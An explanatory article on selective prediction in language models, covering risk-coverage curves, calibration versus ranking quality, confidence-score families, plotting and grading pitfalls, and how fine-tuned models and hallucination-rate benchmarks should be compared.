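# Risk-Coverage Curves and Whether Selective Prediction Makes Fine-Tuned Models Safer

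## Selective prediction and the claim made for fine-tuned models

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. A person or another system must then deal with the unanswered inputs, but abstaining can lower the error rate among the answers the model gives. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off, with the share of inputs answered on one axis and the error rate among the answers on the other. Engineers have studied the trade-off since the 1950s, when the inputs were characters printed on cheques. Today the inputs are often questions put to a language model, and some researchers take a better curve as a sign of a safer model.

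### A model that may pass questions to a doctor

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general language model on medical questions with known answers and uses it to answer questions from staff. The system can abstain from answering a question, which then goes to a doctor. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis on selective prediction, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives a similar example in which a diagnostic model can flag a tumour for a radiologist when it is uncertain whether the tumour is benign or malignant.

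Such a system has three parts: an answering model, a confidence score and a threshold. The answering model *f* takes a question *x* and produces an answer *f(x)*. The confidence score *κ(x)* is a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A simple choice is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. The system abstains when the score is below the threshold *τ*, so the hospital sees *f(x)* if *κ(x)* ≥ *τ* and otherwise calls the doctor. An engineer can replace the score without changing any answer *f(x)*.

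To measure the system, the hospital runs it on *N* test questions. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the system answers question *i* and 0 if it abstains, and let *eᵢ* be 1 if the model's answer to question *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

coverage = (Σ *aᵢ*) / *N*

selective risk = (Σ *aᵢeᵢ*) / (Σ *aᵢ*)

selective accuracy = 1 − selective risk

Suppose the model has the right answer to 800 of 1,000 questions. Its full-coverage risk, the error rate when it answers everything, is 20%. With the threshold at 0.7, the system answers 600 questions and gets 540 right. Coverage is 60%, selective risk is 60/600, or 10%, and selective accuracy is 90%. Each threshold gives a pair of coverage and selective risk, called an operating point, and moving the threshold through all its values traces the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage because there are no answers to divide by.

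Of the 400 questions the doctor receives in this example, the model would have got 140 wrong and 260 right, so most of the doctor's extra work is unnecessary. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), which describes a system that defers doubtful cases for review, reports both selective accuracy and the fall in the number of errors let through. In the example above, that number falls by 70%, from 200 to 60, while the selective risk only halves. Part of the 70% reduction comes from answering fewer questions.

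A filter placed after the model, as here, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) distinguishes this approach from training a model to decline in its own output. The hospital can move the filter's threshold, but a model trained to decline has only one operating point unless it also produces a score. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates two kinds of abstention by clinical models, requests for more information about the patient and transfers to a clinician, because a plain answer-or-abstain test can hide the difference.

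### Calibration and ranking quality

Selective prediction depends on ranking quality, which is how reliably right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Ranking quality is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It differs from calibration, the property people often cite when a model has good confidence scores. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right.

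Four answers are enough to pull the two apart.

| Answer | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | right | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated on these four answers, since it marks them all 0.50 and half are right. But it is useless for choosing among them, because any threshold accepts all four or none, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Score B is badly calibrated. Its average is 0.325 although half the answers are right, and it scores both right answers below 0.5. Yet a threshold of 0.33 accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of zero. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. According to *Reading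 Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), once the answers are fixed, the performance of a threshold rule is determined by how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

Repairing a score's calibration therefore need not improve the curve. Doubling every value of Score B gives 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50. This changes the calibration but not the order, and a threshold of 0.66 now accepts the same inputs that 0.33 did before. The same holds for any strictly increasing function of the score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if the order stays the same, the system accepts the same inputs at each coverage, so its selective accuracy at that coverage stays the same.

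Two common calibration methods fall outside this rule. Histogram binning gives every score in a range the same value, which destroys the order within that range. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can reorder inputs, though usually only slightly, because the top probability also depends on how the outputs for the other options are spread. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three image classifiers, calibration improved each time, but the distance from an ideal ranking hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the inputs, reduced that distance most. Better calibration in a fine-tuned model is therefore not enough to show that its risk-coverage curve is better.

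### From Chow's rule to deep networks

Calibration does matter to anyone who wants to set the threshold by reasoning about costs, which is where the subject began. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read printed characters from business documents. Bad printing and noise in the equipment made some characters ambiguous, and a misread digit did more harm than a rejected one. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, put a cost on errors, on rejections and on correct readings, and derived the rule with the lowest expected cost. Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the rule in its familiar form: reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class is below 1 − *t*, where

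*t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer)

Suppose a right answer costs the hospital nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a doctor's time costs 0.2. An answer that has probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer only when *p* is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure and points out that the exact probability is irrelevant, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the system does have to know whether the true probability is above 0.8. A hospital that applied this cutoff directly to Score B would send all four answers to the doctor, including the two right ones.

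Chow also saw that increasing rejections seldom reduces errors by the same number, because the machine rejects some characters that it would have read correctly. Under the optimal rule, the slope of the error rate against the rejection rate at any point is −*t*. In the hospital's case, about 20 of the next hundred answers withheld at the cutoff would be wrong and 80 would be right. As the system withholds more, *t* falls, and removing each further error means withholding more good answers. Error rates in the older papers can mislead readers because Chow divided errors by all inputs, while selective risk divides them by the answered ones. The system with 60 errors in 600 answers would have an error rate of 6% by Chow's measure and a selective risk of 10%.

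Chow's solution assumes that the underlying probabilities are fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked what a learner can achieve from a finite sample without knowing them, and named the "risk-coverage (RC) trade-off". They treated a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function, and defined coverage and risk over the whole population of inputs, so a test set can only estimate them. They showed that, even for tasks where a perfect classifier exists, a learner that uses linear classifiers and must have zero error may have to reject every input in the worst case.

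*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought selective prediction to deep networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought that meaningful penalties, such as one for disengaging an autopilot, were too hard to set in many applications. Their method instead lets the user choose a tolerable error rate and guarantees it with high probability. They took image classifiers that were already trained and put a threshold on a score, noting that the score only has to rank the answers and need not be a true probability. The risk-coverage curve depends on this score as well as on the model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same classifier at 60% coverage had an error rate of 10% when the score was the network's highest output probability, and more than 20% when the score came from repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

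Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the goal is to minimise total cost, maximise coverage under a limit on selective risk, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a floor. In each case, the system answers when the expected loss on an input is below a cutoff and abstains when it is above, and it may choose at random when the loss equals the cutoff. A hospital can therefore start from its costs, its tolerance for error or the number of doctors on duty, and only the cutoff will differ.

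### What fine-tuning changes, and the claim about trust

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on narrower data or with a new reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, is commonly done this way. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the better ones more frequent.

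Either method can alter all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adapters let developers carry out the training with fewer computing resources, by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the addition might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers.

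Any of these can change the answers, the scores, or both. Selective accuracy sometimes rises. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. For a Llama model, selective accuracy averaged over all coverages and four datasets rose from 0.57 to 0.62 after this training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* makes good selection itself the training goal.

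*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on scientific claims and on questions about biomedical abstracts, takes lower risk at a given coverage to "indicate safer behavior", because more of the errors are then among the withheld answers. In the strongest form of the argument for fine-tuning, a hospital tests a model before and after fine-tuning on the same questions and lets both versions answer the same share. If the fine-tuned version makes fewer errors among its answers, the argument is that it knows when it is wrong in the one sense that matters to the hospital, because its mistakes go to the doctor. On this view, the hospital can trust it with more, by letting it answer harder questions or by checking fewer of its answers.

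This is a serious argument. "Knows" here means only that wrong answers tend to get low confidence scores, so the argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this. Two models may each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one may scatter its 200 errors across all levels of confidence while the other gives them its 200 lowest scores. The second model could abstain on those 200 questions and answer the other 800 without a mistake. Rabanser's thesis adds that an abstention rule turns vague uncertainty into something an outsider can audit.

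There are also early reasons for doubt. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that instruction tuning sharpened confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Withholding the least certain fifth of one model's answers raised its accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites work by Machcha and colleagues in which strong diagnostic performance did not guarantee appropriate abstention. The claim therefore raises several questions:

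1. Did fine-tuning make the score better at ranking, or did the model simply get more questions right?
2. Did both versions answer the same share of questions, and is the difference larger than the luck of the test set would produce?
3. What happened to the scores of the answers that are still wrong?
4. Can training teach a model to withhold its own wrong answers without withholding many right ones as well?
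5. Will a threshold chosen on one set of questions keep errors down on the next?
6. Does the curve hold at another hospital, and for each group of patients as well as on average?
7. If it does, is the whole arrangement safer, given that selective risk counts a harmless slip and a fatal dose alike and leaves out what the doctor does with the questions passed on?

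## Drawing a risk-coverage curve from test results

Drawing a risk-coverage curve requires a grade and a confidence score for each test answer. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the grades and scores.

### From graded answers to a plotted line

A hospital that wants a curve for its model would take these steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error, and who or what grades the answers.
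2. Choose a confidence score and compute it for every answer.
3. Sort the *n* answers from the highest score to the lowest.
4. At each rank *i*, count the errors among the top *i* answers and divide by *i*. This is the selective risk when the system answers only those *i* questions.
5. Plot it against coverage, *i*/*n*.

The hospital should decide how to grade answers before it looks at any scores. It needs to decide whether an answer that names the correct drug but leaves out the dose is right, and how to count replies such as "I don't know." Counting these replies as errors raises the risk at full coverage, while counting them as abstentions makes the curve stop short of 100% coverage. Such replies can be common. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators label 180 answers from two language models in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, and 37 of those answers were abstentions.

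Suppose Model A answers ten questions and, after sorting by confidence, its errors fall at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10.

| Rank | Outcome | Coverage | Errors so far | Model A's selective risk | Risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 40% | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |
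| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Each row gives one point on the curve, and moving up the table means raising the threshold. The curve is jagged because, as coverage grows, the risk jumps at each error and then falls a little with each right answer. Raising the threshold can therefore increase the selective risk. Cutting Model A's coverage from 60% to 50% withholds a right answer and raises the risk from 1/6 to 1/5.

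The plot needs two reference lines. One is for random abstention, which gives a flat line at 40%. If the hospital withheld answers at random, the remaining answers would on average have the same error rate as the full set at any coverage. A curve above this line means that the score tends to rank errors above correct answers. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports an example in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 85.3% over all its answers, but only 55.1% over the most confident 30% and 11.3% over the most confident 10%.

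The other reference is a perfect ranking, which puts all six right answers before the four wrong ones. Its risk stays at zero up to a coverage of one minus the full-coverage risk, here 60%, and then rises because only errors remain. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) describes this ranking as optimal in hindsight, since building it requires the grades. Model A already matches this ranking's risk at 80% coverage, where both of the withheld answers are wrong. To get a lower risk at that coverage, Model A would need more right answers, not just a different confidence score.

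Some published plots show accuracy against the share of questions rejected. This is the same curve with both axes reversed, so Model A's point at 80% coverage and 25% risk becomes 20% rejection and 75% accuracy. Plots also differ at zero coverage, where selective risk is undefined. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) starts its curves at perfect accuracy, while *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) starts at a risk of 1. It is safer to begin the line at the first answer.

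### Where the confidence score comes from

There are dozens of confidence scores for language models. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them on medical consultations. Of these, 16 need access to the model's internal states, so they can't be used with closed models. Most scores belong to one of five families.

The simplest score uses token probability. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. To correct for length, many systems average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which in this example is equivalent to a score of √0.72, or about 0.85.

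Stated confidence works with any model that returns text. The tester prompts the model for an answer and then for a confidence score, usually from 0 to 100. Models tend to use few of the available scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models each used between 15 and 28 distinct values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

In self-checking, an engineer puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt and asks the same model whether the answer is true. The score, P(True), is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.75. If these probabilities are unavailable, the engineer can ask several times and use the share of "True" replies as the score. *Evaluating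 and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests this variant.

A fourth family measures agreement across samples. The system draws several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the wording and content, and checks how often they agree. For free text it has to compare meanings. Semantic entropy does this by putting two answers in the same group when each implies the other. If a share *pₖ* of the answers falls in group *k*, then

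semantic entropy = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Low entropy counts as high confidence. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) distinguish scores like this, which describe the whole spread of possible answers, from scores like P(True), which apply to the particular answer the user will see.

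A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a question. An engineer trains it on questions with graded answers to predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a probe consistently beat a random baseline and needed the least compute to run of the methods compared.

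The table below compares what each family needs. The multiples are token counts relative to giving the label alone, which Merdjanovska and colleagues measured for the model Qwen3-32B on classification tasks.

| Score | Access needed | Cost for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | text only | 1.7× |
| Self-checking | token probabilities, or text if repeated | at least one more call, with a short reply |
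| Agreement across samples | text only | 4.0× with four samples; free text also needs comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | activations, and graded questions for training | very little after training |

A confidence score that takes more compute doesn't guarantee a better curve, and the best type of score varies with the model. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), stated confidence from gpt-oss-120b gave a better curve than self-checking or token probability. The risk under token probability stayed fairly high even at low coverage. Stated confidence also did well for the smaller gpt-oss-20b in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, but for Qwen3-8B it didn't consistently beat random scores. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models whose yes-or-no confidence signal did not pass a validity check, but its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.769.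 The curve depends on the score as well as the model, as it did for the image classifiers that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested.

### Testing a self-check and a probe

Phalod tested whether self-checking justifies an extra model call. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The baseline score was the probability of that option after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one. The self-check scored the same chosen answers, so any difference between the two risk-coverage curves comes only from how the two scores rank those answers.

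For the model Qwen-7B, the error rates among the answers given were:

| Score | ARC-Challenge, 80% coverage | ARC-Challenge, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
| Self-check | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Summed token probability | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.257 |

The model's error rate on ARC-Challenge was 0.398 at full coverage. Withholding a fifth of the answers based on average token probability barely reduced it, while withholding a fifth based on the self-check cut it by almost a third. On TruthfulQA, the self-check's advantage over average token probability at 80% coverage was half as large.

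The summed log-probability in the last row, which isn't corrected for length, did better than the self-check at three of the four points and needs no second call. But the comparison measures more than ranking, because the summed score also selects the answer and may select a correct one more often. On ARC-Challenge the two curves cross, with the self-check ahead at 50% coverage and behind at 80%.

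The self-check made results worse for some models. On TruthfulQA, it lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than chance. Rewording the prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on the same questions from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a model may notice weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though he says the experiments don't establish this. The explanation is plausible, because a model that has absorbed a misconception would probably endorse it again when asked to check.

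Agreement across samples has a related weakness, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call this the "confidently wrong" regime in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of trivia questions and two sets of biomedical and medical questions. Many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers had a semantic entropy at or near zero, and these included both right and wrong answers.

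This limits how low the risk can go. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 45 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still lets the model answer any questions gives 30% coverage and 15% risk, so the hospital can't reduce the risk further by tightening the threshold. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit for Ministral-8B on the biomedical questions, where the entropy-based scores could bring the risk down to 15% only at trivial coverage.

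They addressed this by adding a probe, which gave different scores to answers that shared an entropy of zero and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. On the trivia questions, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC with Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and the probe had the higher AUROC with Qwen (0.888 against 0.844). The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each added some information. A logistic regression on both generally ranked answers better than entropy alone and gave a better risk-coverage trade-off in most cases. The researchers fitted this regression on the same data as the probe, which they acknowledge makes its results slightly optimistic. The probe also requires graded examples, and adding it to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system meet its target error rates on the difficult medical questions.

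### How the plot can mislead

Tied scores reduce the number of operating points. Suppose Model A states a confidence of 95 for its top four answers, 90 for the next four and 70 for the last two. A threshold must accept or reject each group as a whole, so the only possible points are 40% coverage with 25% risk, 80% with 25%, and 100% with 40%. The point at 20% coverage with zero risk is no longer possible. A program that sorts the answers will still put tied ones in some order, perhaps their order in the file, and plot points that no threshold can produce. At 10% coverage, it would show a risk of either 0 or 100%, depending on which of the top four answers came first. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports results under the tie-breaking most favourable to the language model and notes that random tie-breaking gives worse results.

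Joining the real points with straight lines causes a similar error. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence in labelling short texts as positive or negative, and got eight distinct values. One threshold gave 97.9% accuracy and rejected 23.6% of the answers. The next gave 98.7% but rejected 39.7%, and no threshold gave a result in between. Over four datasets, agreement across samples ranked first of five scores when the researchers joined the points with straight lines, and last when they used steps. Steps are right for a system with a fixed threshold, because coverage stays the same until the threshold passes the next value.

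When token probabilities are available, they can break ties in stated confidence with little extra computation. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the number it wrote. This gave at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. Combining several queries also breaks ties but takes more computation. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found that combining ten queries per question improved the ranking of answers for weak models but could worsen it for strong ones.

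The low-coverage end has another problem, which is that it rests on very few answers. Suppose a larger test finds 1 error among the 20 most confident answers. The observed risk is 5%, but the true rate could be quite different. The usual "plus or minus" formula gives a lower limit below zero here. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed risk *p* among *m* answers, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

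[*p* + *z*²/(2*m*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/(4*m*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

The interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 error in 20 answers, and from 3.8% to 6.5% for 50 errors in 1,000 answers. Model A's zero risk at 20% coverage is based on two answers, so its interval extends to 66%. These intervals apply to a point chosen in advance. They are too narrow if someone picks the lowest point on a curve because it is low, and a guarantee that accounts for this selection needs a stronger bound.

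The choice of confidence score can matter most at low coverage, so a curve that leaves out that end would hide the difference. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tests confidence scores for an image classifier on 10,000 images. At 50% coverage, the 5,000 most trusted predictions contained 8 errors under an entropy score and 34 under a score that combined three signals. At 90% coverage, the counts were 281 and 286.

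A cropped risk axis could make even that last difference look large. The two risks are 3.12% and 3.18%, so on an axis from 3.1% to 3.2%, five extra errors in 9,000 answers would fill more than half the height of the plot. Starting the axis at zero prevents this. An axis that is too long can hide a large improvement. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rises from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 30% coverage. That curve looks nearly flat on an accuracy axis from 0 to 100%, even though the error rate falls from 7.3% to 1.3%. The risk axis should therefore end a little above the curve's highest point.

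Wrong grades distort the curve, especially near the top of the ranking. If the grader marks Model A's most confident answer wrong when it is right, the risk at 20% coverage goes from 0 to 50%. The same mistake at rank 8 changes nothing below 80% coverage. A grader that rejects right answers is therefore especially harmful to scores that rank right answers first. Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores under human and automatic grading and found that automatic grading lowered the best scores' results most. Under a poor automatic grader, the score that ranked first under human grading often came fourth to sixth. They also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used automatic grading, but only 14 of those checked it against human judgment.

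Feng and colleagues show how this can change what a hospital would deploy. They used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches one on a reference list, to choose between the model's stated confidence and adjusted versions of it. Among 141 answers that people had also graded, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The adjusted versions selected this way looked better than the stated confidence under exact match but were worse under the human grades. At a threshold of 0.8, they withheld 57.4 more right answers per 100 than the stated confidence did, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

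Using a language model as the grader usually helps. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), such graders agreed with people better than most measures of word overlap did. They still make mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that a language model given only an incomplete list of correct answers tends to reject those missing from it. The grader also has to be chosen before the methods are compared. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that someone who picks it afterwards can improve the ranking of a favoured method.

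Picking the score on the test data gives the same opportunity. A score made of random numbers has a one in three chance of putting two right answers at the top of Model A's list (6/10 × 5/9). With five such scores, the chance that at least one shows zero risk at 20% coverage is 87%. The hospital should choose the score, its prompt and its settings on one set of questions and draw the curve on another. Sun and colleagues kept 30% of each dataset for testing and fitted their combined scores on the rest. They label the best coverage found by searching the test set as an upper bound.

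### What to show beside the curve

The plot should include both reference lines and an interval at each point that the hospital might use. The hospital should report the number of questions, the full-coverage risk, and the counts of answers and errors at those points beside the plot. It should also report how many correct answers were withheld, since the curve doesn't show this directly. A small histogram of the scores makes ties visible. The description of the method should explain how the score was computed, how much computation it took, which questions the hospital used to choose it, and how often the grader agreed with a person on a sample.

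It also helps to print a few of the answers. In one experiment in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, removing the step that checked evidence gave 100% accuracy and zero risk on scientific claims, but only because the system had collapsed to a default label that happened to match the grades. Reading a few answers would have exposed the fault even though the curve would have looked perfect.

For Model A, the caption might read, "The model made four errors on ten questions. At 50% coverage, it made one error in five answers (95% interval 4% to 62%) and withheld two right answers." The interval includes the 40% risk expected from random abstention, so ten questions are too few to show that the score works better than choosing at random at that coverage.

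## Comparing two models by their curves

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Model A and gets Model B. On the same ten questions, Model B makes two errors where Model A made four, but its errors are at ranks 1 and 8, so the answer it is most confident about is wrong. Whether Model B is an improvement depends on how many questions the hospital wants it to answer, and Model B is better than Model A on some of the usual summary numbers and worse on others.

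### When curves cross

One curve lies below another everywhere if its selective risk is lower, or at least no higher, at every coverage. The lower curve is then said to dominate, and the choice is easy, because whatever share of questions the hospital wants answered, the model with the lower curve makes no more errors. Costs don't change this. If a right answer costs nothing, the average cost per question is

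coverage × selective risk × (cost of an error) + (1 − coverage) × (cost of a referral)

At equal coverage, both models abstain on the same share of questions, so the one with the lower risk does better however we weigh wrong answers against abstentions. Both curves must come from the same questions and the same grader, since easier questions would lower any curve.

Neither Model A nor Model B dominates. Model B's risk starts at 100%, falls to 1/7 at 70% coverage as right answers accumulate, and ends at 20% at full coverage. Model A has lower risk at 10% and 20% coverage, and Model B has lower risk at 70%, 90% and 100%. Their risks are equal from 30% to 60% and at 80%.

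When the curves cross, the choice of model depends on what the hospital needs. If its doctors can only take a certain number of questions, it can fix the coverage and compare the models' risks. If it has a limit on errors, it can fix the risk and compare how many questions each model answers within that limit.

| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% coverage | no errors | 50% risk |
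| 70% coverage | 29% risk | 14% risk |
| Risk of at most 10% | 20% coverage | no coverage |
| Risk of at most 15% | 20% coverage | 70% coverage |
| Risk of at most 20% | 60% coverage | 100% coverage |

Model A suits only a hospital that wants very few answers or tolerates almost no errors. A jagged curve can cross the same risk limit several times, so the last three rows give the largest coverages at which the risk is within the limit.

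### Matched coverage

Published results often give one operating point for each model, at different coverages. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, while another answers 80% and is right on 90%. On 2,000 questions, their results would be:

| | 5% model | 80% model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 99 | 1,440 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 160 |
| Withheld | 1,900 | 400 |
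| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Accuracy when answering | 99% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 28.6% |

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly or declined to answer. It is 1 in 1,901 for the 5% model and 160 in 560 for the 80% model.

The 80% model scores far higher on accuracy over all questions, because that metric counts every abstention as a failure. The 5% model scores higher on selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions a model answers), and its hallucination rate is lower by a factor of more than 500. But the 5% model may have answered only the easiest questions, and the 80% model may be just as reliable on its 100 most confident answers.

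At matched coverage, the two models answer the same share of questions. The hospital can raise the 80% model's threshold until it answers only 100 questions. At this 5% coverage, it is better than the other model if those answers contain no errors and worse if they contain five. The hospital can also lower the 5% model's threshold until it answers 1,600 questions. To match the 80% model there, it would have to get 1,341 of the 1,500 extra questions right, or 89.4%. The curves cross if one model is better at 5% coverage and the other is better at 80%.

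If one model declines in words and gives no score, its coverage is fixed, so the hospital has to adjust the other model's threshold to match it. If tied scores prevent an exact match, the hospital can keep just enough of the tied answers, chosen at random, to make the coverages equal, and average the results over many such choices. Two models with equal coverage answer the same number of questions, but they may answer different ones.

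If neither threshold can move, the two systems can still be compared by total cost. With the costs used earlier, 1 for an error and 0.2 for the doctor's time on a referral, the total is 1 + 380 = 381 for the 5% model and 160 + 80 = 240 for the 80% model. The 5% model has the lower total cost only if a referral costs less than about 0.106 times as much as an error. This calculation doesn't show which model has the better curve.

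### Single-number hallucination scores

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, publishes a hallucination rate of this kind. Its test asks short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and its prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how a grading model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Then:

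hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator is every question the model did not get fully right, including those it abstained on. Selective risk instead divides errors by the number of answers given. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, misstated the hallucination rate's denominator as "total answers" and reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If both were shares of total answers, they would add up to 142%. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

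In late 2026, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of questions. The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so its rate was about 12/21, or 57%, although about 87% of its answers were right, leaving aside the partly correct ones. A model that answers most questions correctly has few left in the denominator, so a small number of errors can produce a high rate.

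The 2025 results show how much coverage can affect the hallucination rate. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Leaving partly correct answers aside again, 44% of GPT-5's answers were right, and 42% of Haiku's. They differed mainly in coverage, with GPT-5 answering about 88% of the questions and Haiku about 38%. If GPT-5 had withheld answers at random until it matched Haiku's coverage, it would still have been right slightly more often, even though its original hallucination rate was three times as high.

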